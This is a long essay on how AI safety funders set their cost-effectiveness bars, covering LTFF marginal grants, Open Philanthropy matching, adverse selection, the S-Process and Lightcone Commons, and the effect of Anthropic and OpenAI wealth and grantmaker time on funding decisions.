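| Median cost | $35,000 | $50,000 |
| Range | $7,000 to $130,000 | $6,000 to $175,000 |
| Grants outside AI | 1, on surviving a nuclear war | 2, on biosecurity |
| Score threshold | Not given | Not given |

The applicants the fund rejected in 2023 were better than the bottom half of its August list of marginal grants. One wanted $50,000 for nine months' work on lie detectors for language models. The applicant had written two workshop papers, one of which placed in the top three in a competition at a leading conference, and had done fairly well with an earlier, smaller grant. In August, the fund had said that with $7.5 million it might give $85,000 to someone whose earlier grant had produced no substantial results. The money raised by September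 covered only about half of the $5 million level, which helps explain why applicants like the lie-detector researcher narrowly missed out.

Other applicants on the 2023 list had less experience. One, who had an undergraduate degree and less than three years of work experience, asked for $40,000 to spend six months building contacts in AI policy in Washington. Another, a software engineer with seven years at prominent technology companies, asked for $50,000, half his old salary, while he retrained for AI safety.

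The 2024 applicants looked stronger on paper, and none of the nine was simply a promising graduate who wanted time to read. One applicant, who requested $60,000 for six months of research on deception in language models, had published at major machine learning conferences and expanded a volunteering programme from 20 people to more than 150. A lawyer who had advised international bodies on AI requested $25,000 to finish a book on the law of catastrophic risk for Yale University Press. Another application was for $50,000 to fund a year of a community-building project in Southeast Asia, which had already grown from 20 active members to more than 250.

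The bar had probably risen if people with better records were on the borderline for similar amounts of money, but there are other possible explanations. The 2024 list includes some accepted grants, which would make it look slightly better even if the bar hadn't moved. Its descriptions also focus on each person's achievements and omit the managers' doubts, whereas the 2023 list includes doubts, such as that the lie-detector researcher's previous results weren't in the top 5%. A publication record may also have become a weaker sign of quality as more people entered the field.

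The median cost rose from $35,000 to $50,000, partly because of longer or larger projects. The $175,000 grant would have paid for three years of doctoral work, at about $58,000 a year, which is less per year than the $130,000 for a one-year researcher on the 2023 list. The higher costs therefore don't establish whether the bar moved, and nineteen fictional grants are too few to measure a change. Without a threshold for either date, nobody outside the fund can check for one.

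A commenter on the 2024 list complained that it didn't show which grants the fund had accepted. The fund had introduced them as narrowly accepted or rejected, but at the end it described them as "at or just below" its threshold, so the commenter couldn't tell whether it had rejected all nine. Marking the accepted ones would have shown readers roughly where the threshold was.

The same commenter asked whether an applicant could pass by requesting 10% to 25% less. A reader had raised this the year before, using the example of a 20% cut, which makes an unchanged project 25% more cost-effective and could easily be enough for a borderline case. The fund replied that it made smaller offers fairly regularly, but that many applicants had other options and a cut of that size often made the grant unattractive to them.

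### Discouraged applicants

The lists were meant for donors, but applicants read them too. One reader wrote that the August 2023 list had moved them towards thinking it was a bad idea to fund their work, because it wasn't as important as the examples. They wondered whether they should earn money to donate instead. Most of those examples were marginal grants or worse, so the reader may have been comparing themselves with projects that the fund would soon turn down.

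Parikh was also a little worried, when he published the rejected grants that November, that they would put off some promising applicants. On balance he thought it better to be open, and he referred readers to an essay on impostor syndrome. A commenter suggested adding some grants that were just above the bar. The fund replied that those looked much the same, because quality no longer dropped sharply around the bar as it once had. The commenter still thought that seeing a few successes would encourage people close to the line, who were the most important ones not to lose because much weaker applicants would be wasting their time and much stronger ones would probably apply anyway. Someone else replied that most people are bad at judging which of these groups they belong to.

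The commenter's suggestion was good because the grants on both sides of the threshold looked alike. Readers who see only rejections naturally conclude that they fall far below the bar. If the fund had shown an accepted project next to a nearly identical rejected one, applicants could have seen how much the decision depended on the money available that month.

The fund generally advised people to apply and not to worry about taking up its managers' time with a weak application, since more applications helped it make better decisions. It also warned them against imitating the projects at the top of the August list, because an applicant's enthusiasm for their own project mattered a great deal to its success. Zhang told rejected applicants that the fund's decisions were noisy and that it was bound to make mistakes consistently, and advised those still excited about their projects to continue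 in their own time or look for money elsewhere.

Some readers also supported publishing the bar. One said that people considering a move to another city for a project needed to know how likely they were to get funding. Another wanted a similar list for community projects, because it would help people recognise when an idea wasn't worth pursuing. Discouraging people in these cases is useful if their projects are unlikely to be funded or aren't worth pursuing.

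### Why a score of 2.9 is not 45% better than 2.0

Fund managers generally scored applications by judging how likely they were to reach the threshold, not by estimating their value per dollar. They were precise only about applications near the threshold, because if a project was clearly going to pass, nobody needed to decide whether it deserved 3.8 or 4.6. The increase in the threshold from 2.0 to 2.9 therefore doesn't show that the cost-effectiveness bar rose by 45%, even though a score of zero supposedly means worthless.

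The scale also stops at 5, so a manager who thinks a project is 100 times as cost-effective as a borderline project scored 2.5 can give it at most twice that score. The scores must therefore compress large differences, and a small increase in the threshold could correspond to a large increase in the standard, or to almost none.

Suppose that grants that score 2.0 remove 0.005 basis points of risk per million dollars. Grants that score 2.9 might remove 0.006 or 0.02. Managers would rank the applications in the same order and fund the same ones in both cases, but the maximum price would fall from $200 million per basis point to $167 million in the first case and to $50 million in the second.

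Comparing scores from different years is also risky because, if a score expresses how likely a project is to pass, it depends on the threshold. A manager who gave a project 2.6 in early 2023, when that was just enough to pass, might reasonably have given the same project a lower score in August. The fund also kept changing managers. Its estimate that the first increase would have excluded 28% of earlier grants assumes that neither the threshold nor the turnover affected the scores, as Bergal acknowledged when she reported it.

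An average score can also hide serious disagreement. Parikh noted that quite a few grants that looked marginal to some managers looked harmful to others, especially the more experienced ones. Scores of 3 and 2.8 average 2.9, and so do scores of 5 and 0.8, but only the first pair comes from managers who agree that the project is moderately good. Parikh and Zhang warned that the final ranking probably didn't represent any individual manager's views very well.

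Converting a threshold into dollars per basis point requires an estimate of how much risk a borderline grant removes. Eth put the cost of the marginal alignment researcher at about $100,000 a year but gave no figure for the risk that researcher would remove. Zhang thought a competent group of funders would have detailed internal estimates of what their grants were worth, and admitted that he and his colleagues had none to offer.

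## How one funder's bar depends on the others

When the Long-Term Future Fund appealed for money in August 2023, Open Philanthropy (OP) was adding $2 to every $1 from the public. The fund advised donors to give elsewhere if another organisation could use their money sufficiently better than the fund's own marginal grants. It put the required multiple at between 1 and 3, "depending on how you view marginal OP money". A donor comparing the fund with another organisation therefore also had to judge what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with the $2.

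### What a matched dollar was worth

Caleb Parikh announced the match with Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, who wrote that the matching money would otherwise probably go to other grants in Open Philanthropy's longtermist portfolio. A donor who gave $1 therefore added $3 to the fund but probably took $2 from those other grants.

Let v be the value of a dollar in those other grants, where a dollar in the fund's marginal grants is worth 1. The donor's gift then has a net value of

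3 − 2v

At one end of the fund's range, Open Philanthropy would have wasted the money, so v is 0 and the gift is worth 3. At the other end, its other grants are as good as the fund's, so v is 1 and the gift is worth 1, because moving $2 between two equally good uses achieves nothing. Zhang worked out the cases where v is 0.1 and 0.9 in the comments on EA Funds' *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, and the other values come from the formula.

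| Value of Open Philanthropy's dollar elsewhere (v) | Net value of a $1 gift to the fund |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 |

The fund's range leaves out the last row, where Open Philanthropy's other grants are better than the fund's. Michael St Jules, a commenter, thought that case was plausible because Open Philanthropy had just raised its own bar and the fund might no longer meet it. If v is above 1.5, a gift does net harm by drawing money out of better grants. Parikh took the match and Open Philanthropy's large earlier grants to the fund as some evidence that Open Philanthropy valued the fund more highly than such a v would imply. But Zabel had warned against reading the match as a strong endorsement, since she wanted it to amplify the judgement of donors outside Open Philanthropy.

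The formula also assumes that the $2 would not have reached the fund without the donor's $1. Open Philanthropy would match at most $1.75 million of donations to the fund, and donors reached that limit by 21 December 2023, more than a month before the offer ended. If later donors would have used up the match anyway, an earlier gift brought in no extra money from Open Philanthropy and was worth only 1, plus the benefit of having the money sooner. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund for the effective altruism community, had the same offer but had claimed only $1.3 million of a possible $3.5 million by then, so each $1 given there probably did bring in another $2.

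Before the match, Open Philanthropy had made fixed grants to both funds. EA Funds acknowledged that an extra dollar from the public could then have led Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less. In that case, the fund's budget stayed the same and the donor's dollar in effect went to Open Philanthropy's other projects. For a donor who thought those projects were half as good as the fund's, giving a dollar had the same value as an extra $0.50 spent by the fund before the match, and $2 under the match.

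### Another funder as a benchmark

In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere advises donors against using a gift to an established fund as the benchmark for every project, partly because the fund's constraints and beliefs may differ from theirs. He also says the Long-Term Future Fund spent only about an hour on each grant, so an organisation that can spend much longer should be able to find better grants. He agrees that people who can't do better than a fund should give to it.

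The benchmark also changes when other donors give. In the five-grant example, the fund's next grant is D, at $200 million per basis point, so a project that costs $300 million per basis point doesn't meet the benchmark. If another donor pays for D, the fund's next grant becomes E, at $500 million per basis point, and the same project does meet it.

In August 2023 Parikh guessed that $100 would be as useful to the Long-Term Future Fund as $140 three months later, or $350 six months later, when the match would be over. The first guess implies that a dollar in the fund's account would lose 29% of its value in three months. The second implies a loss of only 14% in six months, because the match turned the earlier $100 into $300. Parikh called these gut impressions and said they weren't very resilient, which suggests that even the person running the fund couldn't confidently predict its marginal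 value a few months ahead.

Sempere also warns of a game of chicken, in which each funder waits for the other to pay. Suppose two funders both think a $1 million project is worth 3 units. Each also has its own $1 million grant in mind, which it values at 2 units and the other considers worthless. Each can afford either the shared project or its own grant, but not both.

| Who pays for the shared project | Value to the first funder | Value to the second funder |
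|---|---|---|
| First funder alone | 3 | 5 |
| Second funder alone | 5 | 3 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 |
| Half each, with the rest going to their own grants | 4 | 4 |

Each funder does best if the other one pays, so each has a reason to say that the project falls just below its bar. If both refuse to pay, both get their worst result. The conflict would disappear if each valued the other's money as much as its own, since it wouldn't matter who paid. Zhang discussed two donors, Alice and Bob, who each value their own dollars at ten times the other's. He thought that if they knew each other well and cooperated elsewhere, they should find a better arrangement than they would by calculating separately. Zhang saw a similar problem in his own fundraising, where an individual gift mattered less if other donors were about to fill the funding gap and more if they were all waiting for one another.

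Mutual deference, which Sempere calls a recursion problem, is harder to notice. If each funder copies the other's bar, they could agree on a maximum price of either $100 million or $1 billion per basis point, so an outsider can't tell from their agreement which price is right.

Funders have come fairly close to this. The EA Infrastructure Fund set its spending target of $800,000 a month by estimating how much of its past spending met Open Philanthropy's bar for community-building grants. The fund had received only brief input from Open Philanthropy and hadn't checked the result with them. Open Philanthropy provided 84% of the fund's money in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Bergal estimated the new bar at the Long-Term Future Fund while she was both the fund's chair and an Open Philanthropy employee. Parikh announced in 2023 that the chairs of both funds would step down, and that EA Funds was unlikely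 to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy again.

### Projects that other funders have refused

Several donors told a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund that they had paid for projects because they were confident the fund would support the work and they could provide the money faster. The manager looked into these projects and found that the fund had already rejected several of them. The manager also doubted that some of the others would meet the fund's bar.

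Zhang tells this story in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023). Adverse selection here means that the projects still looking for money are worse than they appear, because better-informed funders have already turned many of them down. His examples, which he altered to protect the applicants, include:

- an academic who proposed a supposedly new line of research that a scientist in a neighbouring field recognised as a common one
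- a researcher who had received an earlier grant and reported no results, or any reason for their absence
- a project leader in a sensitive field whom another grantmaker considered seriously lacking in professional competence
- an applicant with a promising proposal whose record raised concerns about integrity (Zhang mentions plagiarism and faked data as the kind of evidence he means)

Other funders later paid for many of the projects on Zhang's list. The Long-Term Future Fund often couldn't warn them because its reasons rested on private information. Public explanations would also have taken time, caused resentment and discouraged good applicants. Zhang noted that other funders often didn't think to ask whether the fund had rejected a project, though asking would have been easy.

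An invented example shows how this changes a small funder's bar. Of 100 applications that look equally good, 60 are sound and 40 have a hidden flaw that makes them worthless. A large funder supports 70% of the sound projects and 10% of the flawed ones. The remaining 18 sound and 36 flawed projects then apply to a small funder, so only a third of its applicants are sound. If it assumes that 60% are sound and estimates on that basis that it is paying $100 million per basis point, it is actually paying $180 million.

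Suppose the large funder runs short of money and supports only half as many projects of each kind. It leaves 39 sound projects and 38 flawed ones, and the small funder's true price falls to about $118 million. A higher bar at a large funder therefore improves the pool of applications left for other funders. Small donors were in this position in the summer of 2023, when the Long-Term Future Fund was holding back grants it considered worth making.

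Zhang also thought it risky to assume that a leftover project must be bad. Most rejected projects had too little expected benefit for their cost, and funders make mistakes. He was once still investigating some doubts about an applicant when another funder made the grant, apparently without the same checks. As far as he could later tell, none of his worries came true.

A commenter from Manifund, another small funder, doubted that guarding against adverse selection deserved much effort, because they believed the best projects were much better than the worst were bad. If one project in 100 does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, a funder who supports all of them does 600 units of net good. But if two projects each do 1,000 units of good and three each do 1,000 units of harm, supporting them all does 1,000 units of net harm. Another commenter replied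 that a start-up investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a reckless grantee can damage the whole field. Both points are reasonable, and together they suggest that small funders should check most carefully where a bad grantee could do serious harm.

### How the S-Process divides the money

The S-Process, short for Simulation Process, lets funders share information and costs before they commit money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described how it worked in a round with six evaluators and two funders, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute.

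Each evaluator gives every project a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do after the project has received a given amount. The curve usually falls as the project receives more. In the algorithm, the evaluators take turns directing money, each time to the project where their own curves show the next dollar doing the most good. They then discuss the results and revise their curves, and the algorithm runs again. Funders draw similar curves for the evaluators, showing how valuable it is to let each one direct another dollar.

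Lightspeed Grants ran alongside that round and also asked its evaluators, who were different, to value each project at several levels of funding. Funders could change their budgets after reading the evaluations. Tallinn was the largest funder of both programmes, and many applicants applied to both, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund waited for the Lightspeed amounts and entered them into its own calculation to avoid giving anyone too much. Both programmes gave money to a third funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, which received $197,659 from Lightspeed and $564,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The two programmes' evaluators therefore helped determine how many applicants the Long-Term Future Fund could accept.

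The process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and $1,561,000 of that came from one group of three evaluators. That year the fund also added a simulated evaluator that used the average of everyone's curves. It gave the institute nothing but provided $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR AI, another AI safety organisation. A project could therefore qualify through a few strong supporters or broad approval, but strong supporters mattered more because the simulated evaluator controlled only about a tenth of the $34.3 million.

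The algorithm also favoured applicants who agreed to take some of their money as a matching pledge, because it counted the outside donations they would need to raise. As in the Open Philanthropy case, the outside money is a gain only if it would otherwise have done less good.

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, drops the special treatment of matching pledges and opens the process to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Evaluators rank projects and mark the point where more money for one becomes no better than money for the next. Funders can rank projects the same way, or rank evaluators and follow their choices. For example, a funder might follow Alice until her next recommendation is only as good as Bob's, and then support both. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3%.

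When several funders want to support the same project or evaluator, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. Evaluators don't know in advance how much money funders will give based on their list, so the platform advises making it considerably longer than the expected budget would cover.

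The platform expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with recommendations due around 23 October 2026. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others gave $10 million. The other amounts on the provisional list came to roughly $14.3 million, including about $5 million from Moskovitz. If Moskovitz had withdrawn, that total would have fallen to about $9.3 million, just short of what Tallinn required, and the round could have lost up to $15 million. Any one of the other funders could have withdrawn without putting Tallinn's money at risk.

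Sharing evaluations should reduce adverse selection, because a funder can read why others dislike a project. But evaluators may restrict who sees sensitive comments, and private concerns were the main problem in Zhang's examples. Nobody can veto a grant, so one funder can still pay for a project that everyone else considers harmful.

Evaluators also have little time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the fund's 2026 round had more than 200 applications even after a first filter. The fund asks evaluators for about 30 hours, which allows at most nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz often spent longer and still felt short of time. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise, which should give them more time for the rest.

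### Two funders and two projects

Suppose Funder X has $300,000, Funder Y has $150,000, and each makes its own ranking of two projects, Alpha and Beta. Each project could use up to $300,000, but the second $150,000 would do less good than the first. X's budget is twice Y's, so X pays two thirds of anything they both support.

| What the money buys | Value per dollar to X | Value per dollar to Y | X pays | Y pays |
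|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, first $150,000 | 10 | 4 | $150,000 | – |
| Alpha, second $150,000 | 6 | 1 | $50,000 | – |
| Beta, first $150,000 | 8 | 10 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Beta, second $150,000 | 3 | 7 | – | $100,000 |

X most wants to fund the first half of Alpha and pays for it alone. X and Y both want to fund the first half of Beta, so they share the cost. X then spends its last $50,000 on more of Alpha, and Y spends its last $100,000 on more of Beta. In total, Alpha receives $200,000 and Beta receives $250,000.

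X's last dollar went to an option it valued at 6 and Y's to an option it valued at 7, so those were their bars for the round, though neither funder announced one. The two bars can't be compared, because each funder uses its own scale and the algorithm uses only the order of the options.

X's bar depends on whether Y is also funding. If Y left, X would pay for the first half of both projects and stop at a value of 8. Alpha would receive $50,000 less, even though Y never gave it anything. If Y instead doubled its budget to $300,000, the two would split shared costs equally and could afford both projects in full. X's bar would stay at 6, but Y's would fall to 4 because Y would help pay for the first half of Alpha.

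The game of chicken is still possible. With the original budgets, X could leave Beta off its list, knowing that Y likes Beta best. Y would then spend its whole $150,000 on the first half of Beta, and X could fund Alpha in full. By X's values, the total good done would rise from 3.3 million units to 3.6 million, but Beta would get $100,000 less.

Mowshowitz says participants can game the system to some extent, but not without being obvious. On Lightcone Commons, Y could also respond by changing its own list. A round closes only when every funder has approved its final grants. If funders keep changing their lists in response to each other, Habryka can broker a compromise or remove a funder.

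## New AI wealth and the shortage of grantmakers and organisations

Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments, which cover technical research, security and building up the field, rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, many times what Lightcone Commons expected to distribute in its first round. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

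In March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because some staff would be helping to start organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. By May, when it was advertising for AI grantmakers, it expected to give away about $1 billion for AI work from Good Ventures alone. It was also advising dozens of other AI safety funders.

Most of this money therefore comes from Tuna and Moskovitz. Some of it may still be AI wealth, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL.

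A commitment can take years to pay out. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If a typical grant lasts two years, $1 billion of commitments pays for about $500 million of work a year.

Grants have also become much larger. Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. By comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund gave just under $35 million in its whole existence, across more than 820 grants, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

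### Shares that donors can't yet sell

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it may still have to issue. Trading began the next day. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money from these shares: a company fund, employees' pledges with a company match, and the founders' pledges. It gives their values at several share prices, which the table converts to the 23 November closing price of $87.64.

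| Source | Approximate value | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has contributed the shares but announced no timetable for spending them |
| Employees' pledges | $21 billion | Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match | $49 billion | Depends on the employees' pledges |
| Founders' pledges | $118 billion | Not legally binding; some shares can't be sold until as late as November 2027 |

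The values change quickly with the share price. The first three rows totalled about $156 billion early on the stock's first day, when it traded at $95 a share, and $144 billion four days later. The $12 billion difference is about twelve times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in the year.

The Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. According to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, it doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or publish its tax returns, as a private foundation would. Anthropic has said little about whom the fund will support. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic might make larger donations to traditional nonprofits or distribute money to "specific populations", and that it cited AI's effects on jobs as one of its concerns. The fund could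 spend heavily without giving anything to AI safety.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Some of this money may already be moving, because non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Many employees will probably put their shares in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose the charities later. No law requires these funds to pay out a minimum each year.

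The founders' pledges are the largest and least certain part. All seven have said they will give away 80% of their equity, but Anthropic told investors that these were "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. In late October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price. At the listing price a few weeks later, the pledges were worth $112 billion. The founders haven't decided on amounts, dates or recipients.

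Outside these three sources, Anthropic has already pledged $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area, $200 million for research on AI and the labour market, and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits. None of this is for technical AI safety. The closest is $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes counts that money as policy spending instead of charity.

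The other large pool belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025. In March 2026 the foundation pledged $1 billion in grants over the next year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*). The pledge is less than 1% of the stake even at the 2025 value, and it covers all causes.

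OpenAI has postponed its IPO to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It also lowered its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion after disappointing interest from investors. A 26% stake would be worth $325 billion at the new valuation, $39 billion less than at $1.4 trillion.

### Ransohoff's $37 billion to $100 billion a year

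The most widely repeated forecast comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) estimates that AI wealth will add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to spend across all causes. The lower figure assumes that donors spend a tenth of about $370 billion in philanthropic assets each year. In her count, the OpenAI Foundation has $220 billion of this, if OpenAI is valued at $850 billion, and Anthropic's founders and employees have the other $150 billion.

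Anthropic's part has grown since she wrote in May. At the November price, the total from the founders, employees and company match is about $188 billion, and the Public Benefit Fund adds $74 billion that she couldn't have counted. But yearly spending is much harder to predict than the assets.

Alexander Berger discussed the estimate in July with Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who studies philanthropy. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger says assets of perhaps $400 billion and a 10% spending rate are both reasonable rough figures, but highly uncertain, because they depend on two volatile companies and nobody has seen a surge like this before.

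Reich thinks the estimate could be far too high. He says that in earlier waves of new wealth, even wealthy people gave only about 1% to 1.5% a year. He expects advisers to steer young Anthropic employees towards donor-advised funds, where the money can sit for as long as the donor likes. But his percentage seems to be a share of personal wealth, while Ransohoff's is a share of money already meant for charity. Berger estimates that donor-advised funds as a group pay out about 20% a year, and the figure is around a quarter according to Fortune (2026). Reich replies that some donors leave their accounts untouched, which the average doesn't show.

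He also says the estimate could be too low. People who expect AI to bring abundance within ten or twenty years have a strong reason to give quickly, since charity may have fewer problems left to solve afterwards.

The AI safety bar depends less on the total than on how much of it reaches the field. The table applies several spending rates to Ransohoff's $370 billion. The 5% rate is the legal minimum for private foundations, and the two shares for AI safety are invented.

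| Assets spent each year | Total for all causes | AI safety's part at 5% | AI safety's part at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $5.6 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 5% | $18.5 billion | $0.9 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 10% | $37 billion | $1.9 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 20% | $74 billion | $3.7 billion | $14.8 billion |

The results range from less than a third to almost fifteen times Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments, so a grantmaker who plans around any one result is mostly guessing.

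Other critics accept that the money will come but doubt that it will change much. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) compares the excitement to earlier enthusiasm for the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott's donations. *The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* argues that donors will have no difficulty spending another $50 billion a year, since American giving grew by $30 billion in the previous year. In *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, staff at the Center for Global Development argue that $50 billion a year can be spent effectively, and suggest developing and distributing new vaccines for poor countries.

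These arguments are much stronger for global health than for AI safety. A field's absorptive capacity is how much money its organisations and people can use well in a given period. Vaccination programmes can use a great deal. Even GiveDirectly, Cotra's example of a charity that could absorb almost any sum, has spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth. Its recipients need mobile phones to receive the money, so in 2026 it raised investment for a supply chain that can deliver many more, at about $15 each. AI safety organisations need researchers and managers, and finding them takes much longer than getting phones.

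### Higher spending at an unchanged bar

None of these funders has said that its bar for AI grants has fallen. Coefficient Giving says it is finding many opportunities it is excited about and approving them faster. It says it has cut steps from its approval process, especially for grants "clearly above our bar", but it still expects to reject many proposals, including good ones. These statements describe more spending and faster decisions, but don't specify where the bar is.

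A commenter who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked why good AI safety organisations still needed money if Coefficient Giving had so much. In May, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker gave four possible reasons. The organisation might want money from other funders, it might have grown since its last grant, it might be waiting for staff to assess it, or it might be able to use more money well, but not well enough to meet the bar. If the fourth reason applied, the bar was still excluding useful work in a year when the budget was growing very fast.

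Spending can grow without changing the bar if the supply of good projects grows too. Suppose the budget in the five-grant example rises from $10 million to $40 million and two new projects appear. One costs $20 million and removes 0.4 basis points of risk ($50 million per basis point). The other costs $10 million and removes 0.08 basis points ($125 million per basis point). The fund can now support six projects, of which D is still the weakest at $200 million per basis point, and E is still too expensive at $500 million.

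The fourfold increase in spending leaves the bar unchanged only because the new money and the two new projects arrived together. Without the new money, the projects would have pushed out D and C and raised the bar to $50 million per basis point. Without the new projects, the fund would have paid for E and had $25 million left over.

Coefficient Giving has described changes that could have produced better projects. In early 2025, its technical team concluded that more capable AI models had made experimental safety research easier, and that the field now lacked money and people more than it lacked promising lines of research. Coefficient Giving published a detailed call for proposals, and its technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

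The organisation also tries to create future grantees. Its first grant to the programme that became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when some students were running it as a side project. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now trains about 100 people at a time. An organisation that grows like this can absorb far more money without becoming less cost-effective. In 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who might start ambitious AI safety organisations, including people now at AI companies.

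Other parts of the expansion make grants more expensive. Coefficient Giving encourages its best grantees to budget for more computing power and for higher salaries to compete for talented staff. If an organisation doubles a researcher's pay and gets the same work, the cost per basis point of that work also doubles. If a funder's maximum is $200 million per basis point, a project that rises from $60 million to $120 million still qualifies, but one that rises from $150 million to $300 million does not. A funder that approved the second project anyway would have lowered its bar, even if it had never accepted a new kind of project.

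Outsiders can't tell from the spending totals which of these has happened. In its account of the expansion, Coefficient Giving doesn't name any project that it once rejected and now funds, like the one that led Zhang to infer a lower bar. It also doesn't update Karnofsky's percentages from 2023.

### A price on grantmakers' time

Coefficient Giving says staff time is now the main thing that keeps it from doing more. It is short of grantmaking capacity, the time and judgement available to find and assess grants. In March it was planning to hire about 70 people in 2026. In a May job advertisement, it said a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year and might move more than $100 million. It added that if it hired one fewer person, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

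A funder in this position has to consider whether a grant is worth the grantmaker's time as well as the money. Suppose a grantmaker has 950 hours and more money than she can give away in that time. The value column below shows how much she would have to spend on grants exactly at the bar to do as much good as each grant. All the figures are invented.

| Proposal | Cost | Hours | Value | Value per dollar | Gain per hour |
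|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand a trusted organisation | $10 million | 100 | $15 million | 1.5 | $50,000 |
| Recruit a founder for a new organisation | $20 million | 800 | $36 million | 1.8 | $20,000 |
| Renew a fairly good programme | $5 million | 50 | $5.5 million | 1.1 | $10,000 |
| Support an independent researcher | $50,000 | 20 | $150,000 | 3 | $5,000 |

The gain is the value minus the cost. The first three proposals use all 950 hours, so she turns the researcher down, even though the researcher would do the most good per dollar. To find 20 hours for the researcher, she would have to drop the renewal, giving up a gain of $500,000 for one of $100,000.

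Her time is therefore worth $10,000 an hour, the hourly gain from the renewal. At that rate, the researcher's grant costs $50,000 in money and $200,000 for 20 hours of her time. The total of $250,000 is more than the grant's value of $150,000. The researcher would qualify only if the assessment took less than 10 hours.

In general, if a grant has value V, costs C dollars and takes h hours that are worth w dollars each, it is worth making when V is greater than C + wh. Dividing by C gives the value per dollar it must reach:

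V / C > 1 + wh / C

The right side is close to 1 for a large grant and much higher for a small one, because checking a small grant doesn't take proportionally less time.

We can roughly estimate w from the Coefficient Giving figures. If a grantmaker moves $30 million a year in 1,500 hours, she moves $20,000 an hour. Without her, the money would wait a year, so an hour of her time is worth only the extra good the money does by going out now. That is $2,000 if a dollar does 10% more good this year than next, and $10,000 if it does 50% more. The next table applies both values to a grant that takes 20 hours to assess.

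| Size of grant | Required value per dollar at $2,000 an hour | At $10,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 2.6 | 9 |
| $50,000 | 1.8 | 5 |
| $150,000 | 1.27 | 2.33 |
| $1 million | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| $10 million | 1.004 | 1.02 |

At the higher price, a $25,000 project has to be nine times as good per dollar as a grant exactly at the bar, while a $10 million project can be almost at the bar. A funder with plenty of money can therefore reject an applicant with a small project, who may wrongly conclude that the project isn't cost-effective enough.

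Coefficient Giving has made several changes that fit this arithmetic. It now makes larger grants, and most need approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to start an AI safety institute. It also closed an open call for AI proposals so staff could spend more time identifying missing organisations and recruiting founders for them. That work takes far more hours per dollar than answering applications, but it can be worthwhile if the organisation later spends tens of millions of dollars.

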